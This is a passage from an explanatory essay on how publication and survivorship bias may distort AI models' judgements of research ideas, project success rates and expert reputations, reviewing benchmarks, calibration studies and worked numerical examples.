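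The test on unpublished ideas comes closest to avoiding publication bias. It used 35 ideas for better ways of prompting language models, which researchers had carried out in an earlier study. A model had suggested about half of them and experts the rest. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties, and the system picked the better of the two in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues do not report how many of the new ideas beat their baselines. If 21 of them had lost, always choosing the baseline would have scored just as well.

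### Rankings from public leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) later collected 11,488 pairs about language tasks from public leaderboards. These rank methods that different research groups have tried on the same benchmark, so no single group chose both sides of every comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which then chose the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. They used the same rule about swapped order as Wen and colleagues, and they put random guessing at 25%.

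The skill carried over only in part. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, the same model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. A version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5% on the test pairs that Wen and colleagues had built, well below the 77% of the larger system trained on pairs of that kind. The untuned model had scored below 3% on those test pairs because its answers depended so heavily on the order of the ideas.

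Leaderboards are selective too, since people tend to add a method when it does well. Recent entries are therefore often the strongest. All but one of the trained models that Mule and colleagues checked strongly preferred newer ideas on the easiest pairs. The version that did best on the pairs from Wen and colleagues sometimes justified its choice by writing that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Choosing the newer idea works well on a leaderboard, but it would be useless to a laboratory comparing two ideas that its assistant proposed on the same day.

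### Agents that expect too much of their own work

An agent that decides for itself what to try next needs to judge how good an idea is, not only whether it is better than another. Smith (2026) tested this in *The Little Scientist* with agents built on the model GLM-4.7. The agents wrote programs to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Before running each program, an agent had to write down the range it expected the score to fall in, and afterwards it received the actual score.

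Smith compared several versions of the agent, five of which had to make these predictions. The score fell inside the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version. Those percentages are hard to interpret alone, because an agent could always be right by giving a very wide range. The direction of the errors is more informative. In four of the five versions, most misses were below the range, so the agents had expected their programs to work better than they did. Their predictions did not improve during a run, although they could consult a record of earlier attempts. A version that made no predictions performed at least as well.

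Training mostly on successful papers would produce this pattern, but there are simpler explanations. An agent that thinks of several changes and tries the one with the highest forecast will tend to overestimate that change's benefit, even if its forecasts are right on average (the winner's curse). Programs also fail because of bugs and other ordinary problems, which lower a score far more often than they raise it. The experiment covered only one task and one model, and other tests had different results. In EDB-Bio, frontier models were on average too pessimistic about biological hypotheses, while in SciPredict the models' confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy.

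A user can correct a consistent error in an agent's forecasts without knowing its cause. If the agent's programs have scored 3 points below its forecasts on average, the user can subtract 3 points from the next forecast. This wouldn't help the agent choose between ideas, because every forecast would drop by the same amount, but it would give a better estimate of the next experiment's result.

### The null result gap

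Chauhan, who described how an AI system could be misled by the early papers on ego depletion, argues that AI research systems will make publication bias worse. The argument starts from a quantity called the null result gap:

gap = share of papers that report success − share of papers whose hypothesis is true

In the field with 1,000 studies, 125 of the 212 published papers (59%) report success, but only about 82 (39%) concern true hypotheses, 80 with positive results and two with null results. The difference between these shares is 20 percentage points. It would have been only 2.5 points if journals had printed every study, so selection accounts for most of it.

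However, the gap does not measure how many null results are missing. The three imaginary fields described earlier publish the same numbers of positive and null papers but have very different gaps.

| Studies done | Papers reporting success | Papers with a true hypothesis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 39% | 0.20 |
| 212 | 59% | 72% | −0.13 |
| 2,500 | 59% | 0% | 0.59 |

The gap in the 212-study field is negative because some of its tests miss real effects. Counts of papers don't show how many hypotheses are true, so Chauhan uses replication rates. For psychology, Chauhan takes 92% as the share of papers that report success and subtracts the 36% of studies that replicated in the Open Science Collaboration's project, which gives a gap of 0.56. This treats every failed replication as a false hypothesis, so the true gap is probably smaller.

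Chauhan then argues that an AI system widens the gap in three steps. It retrieves papers that support a hypothesis more readily than papers that don't, it summarises them too confidently, and it uses an automated judge that prefers positive and exciting claims. Chauhan gives each step a multiplier:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan calls these three numbers first-order estimates and bases them loosely on research about related biases. Nobody measured them in a working system. The 1.4 for retrieval is based partly on the TESS experiments, where strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. But that difference affects which papers exist, and the null result gap already includes it. The 1.2 for evaluation is based on evidence that automated judges favour longer answers and the answer they read first. Neither bias favours positive results unless those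 results are longer or come first.

Chauhan also shows that smaller multipliers, such as 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, still give an increase of about 50%. This is not evidence that the gap grows, because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1. A system that searched trial registries as well as journals might narrow the gap at the first step, but the formula can't represent that. The formula can also give impossible values for the gap. Multiplying psychology's gap of 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares can't be more than 1. Chauhan accepts this and describes the result as an index of how strongly a system favours positive evidence. It could not be a correct prediction of the gap itself, since a gap of 0.56 can grow by a factor of at most about 1.8.

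The individual steps are still plausible, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries of science often overstate their sources. Researchers could measure the whole effect by giving an assistant collections of papers with known shares of null results and checking how far its conclusions differ from what each collection supports. Chauhan proposes experiments of this kind.

Some of the studies that Chauhan cites show that models also overlook failures that are on record. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised similar concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. Publishing more null results would do little to help an assistant that doesn't check whether a paper has been retracted.

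### Can agents collect their own failures?

Bisht and colleagues argue that models trained on published research lack "failure knowledge", meaning knowledge of what scientists tried and gave up. They do not expect larger models to solve this, because more papers about successes don't supply the information that failed experiments would have. However, an agent can run its own experiments, log every result, and calculate from the log how often its ideas succeed. In the main phase of Smith's original project, for example, 17 of about 64 programs improved on the best one so far, so an agent with that log has good reason to expect its next idea to fail.

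Smith's experiments also show that an agent can keep a record of its failures without benefiting from it. The most elaborate version read its past results, wrote down hypotheses and explained why its predictions had been wrong. After 15 attempts, its best program scored 0.79 on average. A minimal version, which received only the task, a starting program and its last attempt, reached 0.89. Smith also calculated that keeping the best program from 15 separate agents, each making one attempt, would give an expected score of 0.85. On a more realistic test, the best programs from all three approaches scored between 0.87 and 0.88, so the record of failures still brought no clear advantage, at several times the cost.

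The successes came mainly from running many programs and discarding the bad ones, which works even if the agent doesn't understand why they were bad. The original project produced a program that beat a standard tool on 88 of 132 proteins and ran 11 times faster. An overoptimistic forecast wastes little time when it can be tested in minutes.

Many sciences don't have such quick tests. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof checker can report an error within seconds. Their main example is the search for better battery materials, where a single attempt to make a compound can take months and the result may be hard to interpret. An agent in that field can't build up thousands of failures of its own, so it depends on other people's. It also has to revise its beliefs when results contradict them. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25,000 agent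 runs in eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and gave up a belief after contrary results in only 26%.

An agent's own experiments can mislead it too. In one of Smith's runs, the agent's score kept rising on the 15 simplified examples it used for practice, but its program's score on the realistic test rose to 0.84 halfway through the run and then fell to 0.70. An agent that tested its ideas against weak baselines would similarly fill its log with false successes.

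Agents could at least share what they find. Bisht and colleagues want every AI system to register its hypotheses in a public database before testing them. Software can do this automatically, which would remove much of the effort that has kept human researchers from registering their plans. Other agents could look up what had already failed, and anyone could count how many attempts preceded each published success. But the companies that run the most experiments may not want to show them to competitors.

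### Training on failed reactions

The most direct evidence that missing failures harm a model comes from chemistry. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, who tried to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions from tens of thousands of published ones. Average errors were 15% or more, while models trained on systematically varied experiments had errors of about 5%. When the researchers changed the balance of outcomes in the training data to match the published literature, which favours successful reactions, the correlation between predicted and real outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. This test isolates the effect of selection much better than comparing different fields could. The harm was greater with fewer training examples.

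Training on failed experiments can also help a language model. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on reactions in US patents to predict what a mixture of chemicals would produce. They wanted to improve it on a narrow family of reactions, in which an atom such as bromine can attach to a molecule in several places but only one product is correct. For training, they had 22 successful reactions and 748 failures, which paired the same kinds of starting materials with products that do not form.

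Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so it could use only the successes. To use the failures as well, Toniato and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to tell successful reactions from failed ones. They then trained the language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for proposing products that the classifier labeled as successes. The table shows how often each method predicted the correct product for new reactions.

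| Successes in training | Failures available | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 748 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 748 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning alone did not improve on the original model, while also using the failures raised accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. With 220 successes, fine-tuning alone worked better than also using the failures. Its accuracy was nearly 14 points higher than with 22 successes, so each additional success raised accuracy roughly 14 times as much as each failure. This makes sense because a success identifies the right product, while a failure rules out just one of the wrong ones. The advantage of using failures when successes were few varied with the choice of training examples, and the method did badly on one of the five random splits.

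The researchers produced the failures in this test by calculating which products would not form. Toniato and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with real laboratory data, counting a reaction as failed if it yielded less than 1% of the intended product. When successes were scarce, the method that used failures raised accuracy on new reactions from 42.7% to 44.1%, where a prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the model's ten best guesses. The gain is small and may not come entirely from using failures, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

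Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 project, led by Paul Raccuglia, in which a model trained on one laboratory's unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at selecting conditions for making new crystals. Most laboratories already have such records in their notebooks. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, recommends electronic notebooks that store every reaction in a standard format, so that chemists could release their failures without writing a paper about each one.

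## Do stories of success distort a model's estimate of how often projects succeed?

Chemists' notebooks hold records of failed reactions, but a company that closes or an app that its developer abandons may leave almost no record. Text about projects therefore comes disproportionately from the ones that lasted, and a model that didn't correct for this would overestimate how often projects succeed. But current models differ widely in the probability they assign to success, and post-training can raise or lower it, so success stories explain at most part of a model's estimate.

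### What survivors leave behind

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that the companies people can observe today are those that haven't closed, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of them. A 2004 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business applies his argument to careers. Organisations promote managers who do well and push out those who do badly, so an ambitious employee who copies the people at the top may be copying risks that ended many other careers.

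A training corpus could overrepresent successful projects because they tend to leave more text behind than failed ones. Publishers have more reason to commission a memoir from a founder who got rich than from one who went bankrupt. A company that closes stops paying for its website. A popular software library collects tutorials and bug reports for years, while an unpopular one may have only the page its author wrote in the first week. City officials whose new bus scheme worked will want to tell other cities about it, but they gain little by describing a scheme they dropped.

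Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) built *VCBench*, a test in which language models judge start-up founders. They removed names and employers from the founders' profiles, then checked whether models could still identify them. In small trials, the models identified unsuccessful founders about a third as often as successful ones. This is a small sign that the models' training text contains less about unsuccessful founders, though successful founders may also have more distinctive careers.

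### Why risk looks good among survivors

Suppose 200 founders each start a company. Half follow a safe strategy, and each of their 100 companies ends up worth $2 million. The other half follow a risky strategy, and ten of their companies end up worth $20 million each while 90 close with nothing. The average result is $2 million for both strategies, but an observer who misses the failures will see an average of $20 million for the risky one.

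| Companies the observer sees | Average with the safe strategy | Average with the risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Survivors and a tenth of the failures | $2 million | $10.5 million |
| Survivors only | $2 million | $20 million |

Suppose a risky strategy is no better on average than a safe one, because ten companies that tried it became very valuable and the others failed. An author who studies the ten most valuable companies will find that all of them took the risk. If only five risky companies had survived, the strategy would be half as good as the safe one on average, but an author who studied the top five would still find that all of them took the risk. Denrell concluded that risky practices can seem to improve performance when they have no effect on it.

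Anyone who knows that 100 founders took the risk can correct the error by dividing the value of the ten surviving companies, at $20 million each, among all 100 founders, which gives $2 million per founder. The survivors' stories don't include the number of founders who took the risk. Denrell thought that people could correct for missing failures statistically but usually don't, because they also misjudge the failures they know about.

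### Disasters and quiet endings

Some failures get far more attention than successes. Journalists and investigators write much more about a bridge that collapses than about the bridges that stay up. People probably write least about projects that end quietly, when a team loses interest or runs out of money. The next table shows 1,000 hypothetical projects and how much people write about each kind.

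| Outcome | Projects | Documents per project | Share of all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100 | 20 | 65% |
| Spectacular failure | 10 | 100 | 32% |
| Quiet abandonment | 890 | 0.1 | 3% |

A reader who judged by the documents would put the success rate at 65% instead of 10%. They would also think that 92% of failures were disasters, when only about 1% are. In a field such as bridge building, where only the accidents make news, they would underestimate the success rate. Selective writing can therefore bias a model's estimates in either direction, depending on the subject.

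### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models from eight developers for a general tilt towards good outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, exercise habits, public policies and similar undertakings. In one, a neighbourhood clothing shop is deciding whether to start selling online. In separate requests, the model estimated the probability that the project would succeed and the probability that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%, so the score for each scenario is

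mismatch = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average mismatch is above zero and pessimistic if it is below. Fourteen models were optimistic, with average mismatches ranging from 4.2 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two pessimistic models were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

Swapping the two answers leaves this score unchanged, so it doesn't measure optimism in the ordinary sense. A model scores +10 whether it gives success 70% and failure 40% or the reverse. The table shows the average answers of six models in a smaller pilot. The last column combines each model's answers into one estimate, which is the average of its probability of success and 100 minus its probability of failure.

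| Model | Success | Failure | Mismatch | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +10 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +4 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −8 | 47% |

GPT-5.4 is classed as optimistic although it gave failure a slightly higher probability than success. All six combined estimates lie between 46% and 51%, and the estimate for Sonnet, which is classed as pessimistic, is no lower than the one for Gemini Pro 3.1. A positive score mostly means that a model gives too high a probability to whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this for GPT-5.4-mini, whose score they attribute to inflating both answers.

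A consistency test also can't show whether a model's estimates are accurate. A model that puts the chance of success at 90% and the chance of failure at 10% has a mismatch of zero, even if only one such project in ten succeeds. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so nobody can say whether an average estimate of about 50% is too high.

The mismatch disappeared in 15 control questions that stated a probability or involved simple games of chance. One gave a university's admission rate as 25%. The model could answer these questions by copying the number or doing easy arithmetic, so they show that the inconsistency arises when a model has to make a judgement. They don't show that a base rate would correct its judgement of an unusual case.

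Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average answer fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which they describe as removing about a third of its 10-point mismatch. But the mismatch is the sum of two answers, so if both fell by 3.5 points, the warning removed about 7 of the 10 points.

A sentence of extra detail had a larger effect. A favourable detail, such as a start-up having kept several customers for years, raised GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet's estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. Some change is reasonable, since loyal customers are evidence of a good business. Without real outcomes to compare with the estimates, the experiment can't show whether the models changed them too much.

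The type of question also mattered. In a pilot with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model to rate how significant a scenario's opportunities and risks were, and the two ratings added up to well over 100 for every model. When they asked how strongly the model would recommend acting and not acting, the ratings added up to less than 100 for six of the seven. A model's mismatch on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its advice on another.

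### How post-training changes the tilt

If models simply inherited optimism from text, base models should all lean toward optimism, because they train on broadly similar documents. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with the chat versions that developers made from them.

| Family | Pairs | Mismatch of the base models | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −12.4 to +16.1 | −16.2 to −5.6 |
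| Llama | 4 | −33.7 to +1.9 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | −17.5 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | +8.0 | −2.8 |

Six of the base models had a positive mismatch and five had a negative one. Post-training lowered the score in every Qwen pair and raised it in every Llama pair. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness more and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness more, but they haven't tested this.

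The language of the question made little difference. Across 17 models and six languages, answers typically varied by 7.2 points between models and by 1.5 points when the same model answered in different languages. If the tilt came directly from writing about success, it might have varied more by language, because such writing probably differs between Korean and Spanish. However, models also apply what they learn in one language to others.

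These results count against the idea that models simply inherit overoptimism from their training text, but they don't rule out some influence from success stories. The score measures how a model tends to answer probability questions, and a base model could have picked up an inflated idea of how often start-ups succeed without showing it here. Some of the base models also struggled with the format. The Mistral model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time, and two of the Llama models did so about 60% of the time. A stronger test would ask base and chat versions about real projects and compare their average forecasts with the share that succeeded.

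### Forecasts of start-ups and crowdfunding

VCBench does use real outcomes. Its 9,000 profiles describe American founders' education and careers before they started their companies, and 9% of them count as successful, meaning that the company was sold or listed for over $500 million or raised more than that. Chen and colleagues put the real rate among comparable start-ups at 1.9%, and included extra successes to make the test more stable. They report each model's precision and recall, which together give the share of founders that it called successful:

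share called successful = recall × 9% / precision

Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted success for about 49% of founders, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 31% and Claude 3.5 Haiku for 26%. The other six models did so for 5% or less, including 0.7% for GPT-5. The low figures don't show pessimism, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gave every founder a 9% chance would answer "no" every time. But Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly predicted success too often, since only 12.6% of the founders it picked had succeeded. The literature that all the models learned from can't easily explain such large differences between models of a similar period.

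In *PHBench*, Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) avoided part of the survivorship problem by choosing start-ups at launch. They collected 67,292 featured posts from Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products, and looked up which companies raised a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. Only 528 of the posts (0.78%) were followed by one. The researchers gave three Gemini models this rate and figures such as votes, comments and team size, but no names or descriptions.

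The models' average forecasts were 0.5%, 0.5% and 1.3%, so none of them greatly overestimated the number of successes. They were less good at identifying which launches would succeed, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.73, compared with 0.83 for a simple statistical model trained on other launches from the same years. Ihlamur and colleagues didn't run the test without stating the success rate, so it is unclear what the models would have forecast on their own.

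Models can rank projects very well when they have a full description. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Models compared every pair and picked the project they expected to raise more, and the researchers registered the predictions before the campaigns ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking. The best of three investors with business school training reached 0.45, and the combined judgement of 346 managers reached 0.19.

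This was a fair test of foresight, because the projects had no outcomes yet to recall and none had disappeared from the record. But it measured only how the models ranked the projects, so it can't show whether the models overestimated how much the projects would raise.

The clearest recent case of excessive optimism comes from mathematics, where people publish proofs but seldom write up failed attempts. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a model's forecasts of its own success on 87 open conjectures. The forecasts averaged 62%, but the model solved nine conjectures (10%). The forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures. The model solved four of the 17 it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%).

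Missing accounts of failed attempts could explain this confidence, but so could post-training that rewards a confident manner. Every forecast in the set was also at least 50%. If the conjectures were included because the model rated them highly, the winner's curse would explain part of the gap. The coding agents in the previous section also mostly overestimated their programs' scores.

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a habit known as the planning fallacy. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found the opposite error in language models, which overestimated the time they needed for their own tasks by a factor of four to seven. They predicted minutes, as if a person were doing the work, for tasks that took them seconds. This error does seem to come from text, which mostly describes how long things take people, but it makes the models' forecasts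 too cautious.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The questions have clear answers, so researchers can use them to score forecasts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models 300 questions from KalshiBench, a test built from the American market Kalshi. The questions were all settled after the models' training data ended, and the answer to 40% of them was "yes". Each model had to answer yes or no and then state the probability of "yes".

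Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident and that only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a constant forecast of 40%, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.240. But the other models' probabilities don't match their answers.

| Model | Answered "yes" | Gave "yes" a probability of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32% | 86% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28% | 76% |
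| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | over 99% |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but only one of the probabilities it gave for "yes" was below 50%. It was probably giving its confidence in its own answer, whether that was "yes" or "no". If so, the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes", and the very poor calibration that Nel reports for GPT-5.2 is mostly an artefact of this mismatch. The same problem seems to have affected the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen figures, but less severely.

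The yes-or-no answers don't have this problem, and they show no sign of optimism. All five models answered "yes" less often than the events happened. But "yes" isn't always good news, since a question can ask whether a company will go bankrupt.

A larger and newer test, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), used 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On questions settled after the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the share of "yes" outcomes did worse, at 0.216. Qwen2.5 32B did about as well as the constant forecast, and the 7B version did worse. The newer Claude models were no more accurate than the older ones.

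The constant forecast had an advantage because it used the true share of "yes" outcomes, which the models were not given. Even so, misestimating how often events happen accounted for only a small part of the error. Li and colleagues broke down Claude Opus's score, 0.193 in this analysis, and found that perfect calibration would have improved it by only 0.012. Most of the remaining error came from failing to distinguish which events would happen.

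Forecasts about science again show that whether a model leans toward "yes" or "no" depends on the model. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares accuracy on questions whose answer was "yes" with accuracy on altered versions whose answer was "no". GPT-4o got 19% of the first kind right and 77% of the second, so it mostly answered "no". GPT-5.4 leaned toward "yes", getting 64% and 40% right, and the most extreme model answered "yes" almost every time. None of the models listed did much better than chance when both kinds of question counted equally.

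### Giving the model a reference class

A forecaster can start from the base rate of a reference class, which is a group of comparable past cases. Suppose 2% of start-ups succeed, and a strong founding team is five times as common among those that succeed as among those that fail. A start-up with such a team has odds of success of 5 × 2/98, or a 9% chance. A model that had learned from success stories that 30% of start-ups succeed would put the chance at 68%, even if it weighed the evidence about the team perfectly.

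Asking a model to think of a base rate helps slightly at most. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 forecasting questions. Telling the model to begin with the historical frequency of similar events improved the Brier score by 0.011, from a little over 0.2, and chance could explain the gain. Warning the model against overconfidence had no effect. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which also starts from a base rate, worsened the score by 0.030.

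One likely reason is that the model has to recall the base rate from the same lopsided text. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) still includes this step in its instructions for forecasting agents, so that a vivid but atypical story doesn't dominate the estimate. An agent that can search for the base rate is more likely to start from the right one.

Supplying real data seems to work much better. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a test in which models received descriptions of various AI agents and their success rates on cybersecurity tasks, then estimated the rate for a described agent whose result had been withheld. The two frontier models had average calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, whereas predicting the average of the other agents would have missed by 12 to 20 points. The models were therefore combining the reference class with information about the particular agent.

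Past outcomes can also be used to correct a model's forecasts after it has made them. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a simple curve between Claude Sonnet 4's earlier forecasts and the results, which cut the model's average calibration error from about 10 points to 3. The correction did not change how well the model ranked events, and its Brier score improved only from 0.146 to 0.129. The human forecasts scored 0.061. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that training a model on settled questions improved its calibration on 965 new ones and made low probabilities much more common, so the original model had probably expected too many of the events to happen.

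The user still has to choose the reference class. In the Product Hunt data, 0.8% of all launches led to a Series A, but the rate was 1.3% for launches in 2020 and 2.4% for financial technology products. A financial technology product launched in 2020 belongs to all three groups. The narrower groups are more relevant, but they contain fewer successes to count.

A reference class can also have missing cases. Ihlamur and colleagues used the Crunchbase database to check which launches were funded. About four fifths of the launches with a working website matched no company there, and the researchers counted all of these as unfunded. Some may have raised money that the database missed, which would make the true rate higher. The data also leaves out projects that founders gave up before launch, so even an accurate rate would overstate the chances of someone who has only an idea.

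## Is a renowned expert a good author to imitate?

Survivorship affects which experts become famous, too. People write more about the forecasters and scientists whose predictions came true, and a language model told to answer as one of them draws on that writing. Whether imitating an expert helps depends partly on how the expert became famous. A long, complete record of checked predictions is good evidence of skill, but a single spectacular call can be evidence against it. In most controlled tests, telling a model that it is an expert has changed its style more reliably than it has improved its accuracy.

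### How hindsight edits a reputation

Suppose an economist makes 20 predictions over a career and half of them come true. After a recession that the economist foresaw, journalists quote the prediction, but few look up the ten misses. Some of those misses were also vague enough for readers to count as hits. A warning of "turbulence ahead" fits a stock market fall, a banking scandal or an election upset.

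Later writers may credit famous people with things that somebody else said. People attribute to Niels Bohr, Mark Twain and Yogi Berra the joke that prediction is difficult, especially about the future, but at most one of them can have thought of it first. Each misattribution gives a text predictor one more document that links a famous name to a good line.

Even a published score can be reported without its context. The website Big Think criticised the *Wall Street Journal* for writing about the winners of its 2012 ranking of economic forecasters without mentioning their earlier results, although a different forecaster came top almost every year.

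### Nine hits out of ten

Imagine 1,000 forecasters who each make ten yes-or-no predictions. Fifty are skilled and are right 70% of the time, while the other 950 are guessing and are right half the time. Anyone with at least nine hits becomes famous. The chances of this are:

skilled: 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.149

guessing: (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.011

On average, about 7.5 skilled forecasters and 10.2 guessers will become famous, so about 42% of the famous are skilled. Only 5% of all the forecasters are skilled, so fame is useful evidence of skill. But the famous forecasters were right in about 91% of the predictions that made them famous, and they will be right in only about 58% of their later ones (0.42 × 0.7 + 0.58 × 0.5).

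Longer records separate skill from luck much better, even with a lower bar.

| Hits needed for fame | Skilled forecasters who qualify | Guessers who qualify | Famous forecasters who are skilled | Their later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 42% | 58% |
| 35 of 50 | 28 | 3 | 90% | 68% |
| 70 of 100 | 27 | Fewer than 0.1 | 99.9% | 70% |

The records also have to be complete. Suppose everyone makes 20 predictions, but the public remembers only the hits, and nine hits are enough to become famous. Nearly all the skilled forecasters will qualify, but so will 75% of the guessers, and only 6.5% of the famous will be skilled. Vague predictions have a similar effect. If each forecaster makes ten predictions and the public reinterprets a third of the misses as hits, about 19 skilled forecasters and 99 guessers will appear to have nine hits. The share of famous forecasters who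 are skilled then falls from 42% to 16%.

### Fame from one striking call

Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals predict extreme events more often and are sometimes right. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters to argue that an accurate extreme prediction can indicate poor judgement.

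In the survey data, the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme events (six) had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to an interview with Denrell (2013), *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Another forecaster correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected low inflation, and credited the prediction to a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. The same forecaster had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

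Denrell doesn't think all success is luck. Nobody wins an Olympic sprint without being very fast, whereas chance plays a large part in trading shares or starting a company. He also considers Nate Silver a good forecaster. Silver correctly predicted the winner of every state in the 2012 US presidential election, and his forecasts were precise but broadly agreed with what many others were saying.

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster, which favours those who always predict one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. A well-informed forecaster knows the predictable part and uses it as the forecast. An "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5 to the forecast.

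| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's error is about four times as large overall, but slightly smaller when only the highest outcomes count. Lerch and colleagues note that the public saw economists who had foreseen the 2007–08 financial crisis as better forecasters. A fairer test would take every crisis that an economist predicted and count how many happened.

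### Prominence and overconfidence

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided hindsight by collecting thousands of predictions from hundreds of experts over almost 20 years. He reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and the experts divided ten points among them by how likely they thought each was.

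In The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock considers whether newspapers and broadcasters weed out pundits with poor records or prefer those who cater to popular prejudices, in which case more famous pundits could be less accurate. He thought his results were closer to the second view.

Tetlock also found that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, a finding Menand quotes in *Everybody's an Expert*, a review of the book. Tetlock gave one reason in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, saying that diffident experts don't get much media attention. He also said that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Clinton lost, so a 70% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.49 and a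 98% forecast earned 0.96, where lower is better.

Fame is similarly unrelated to accuracy among stock market commentators. Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* describes a ranking in which well-known names were scattered from top to bottom. The accuracy of those it mentions ranged from 22% to 55%.

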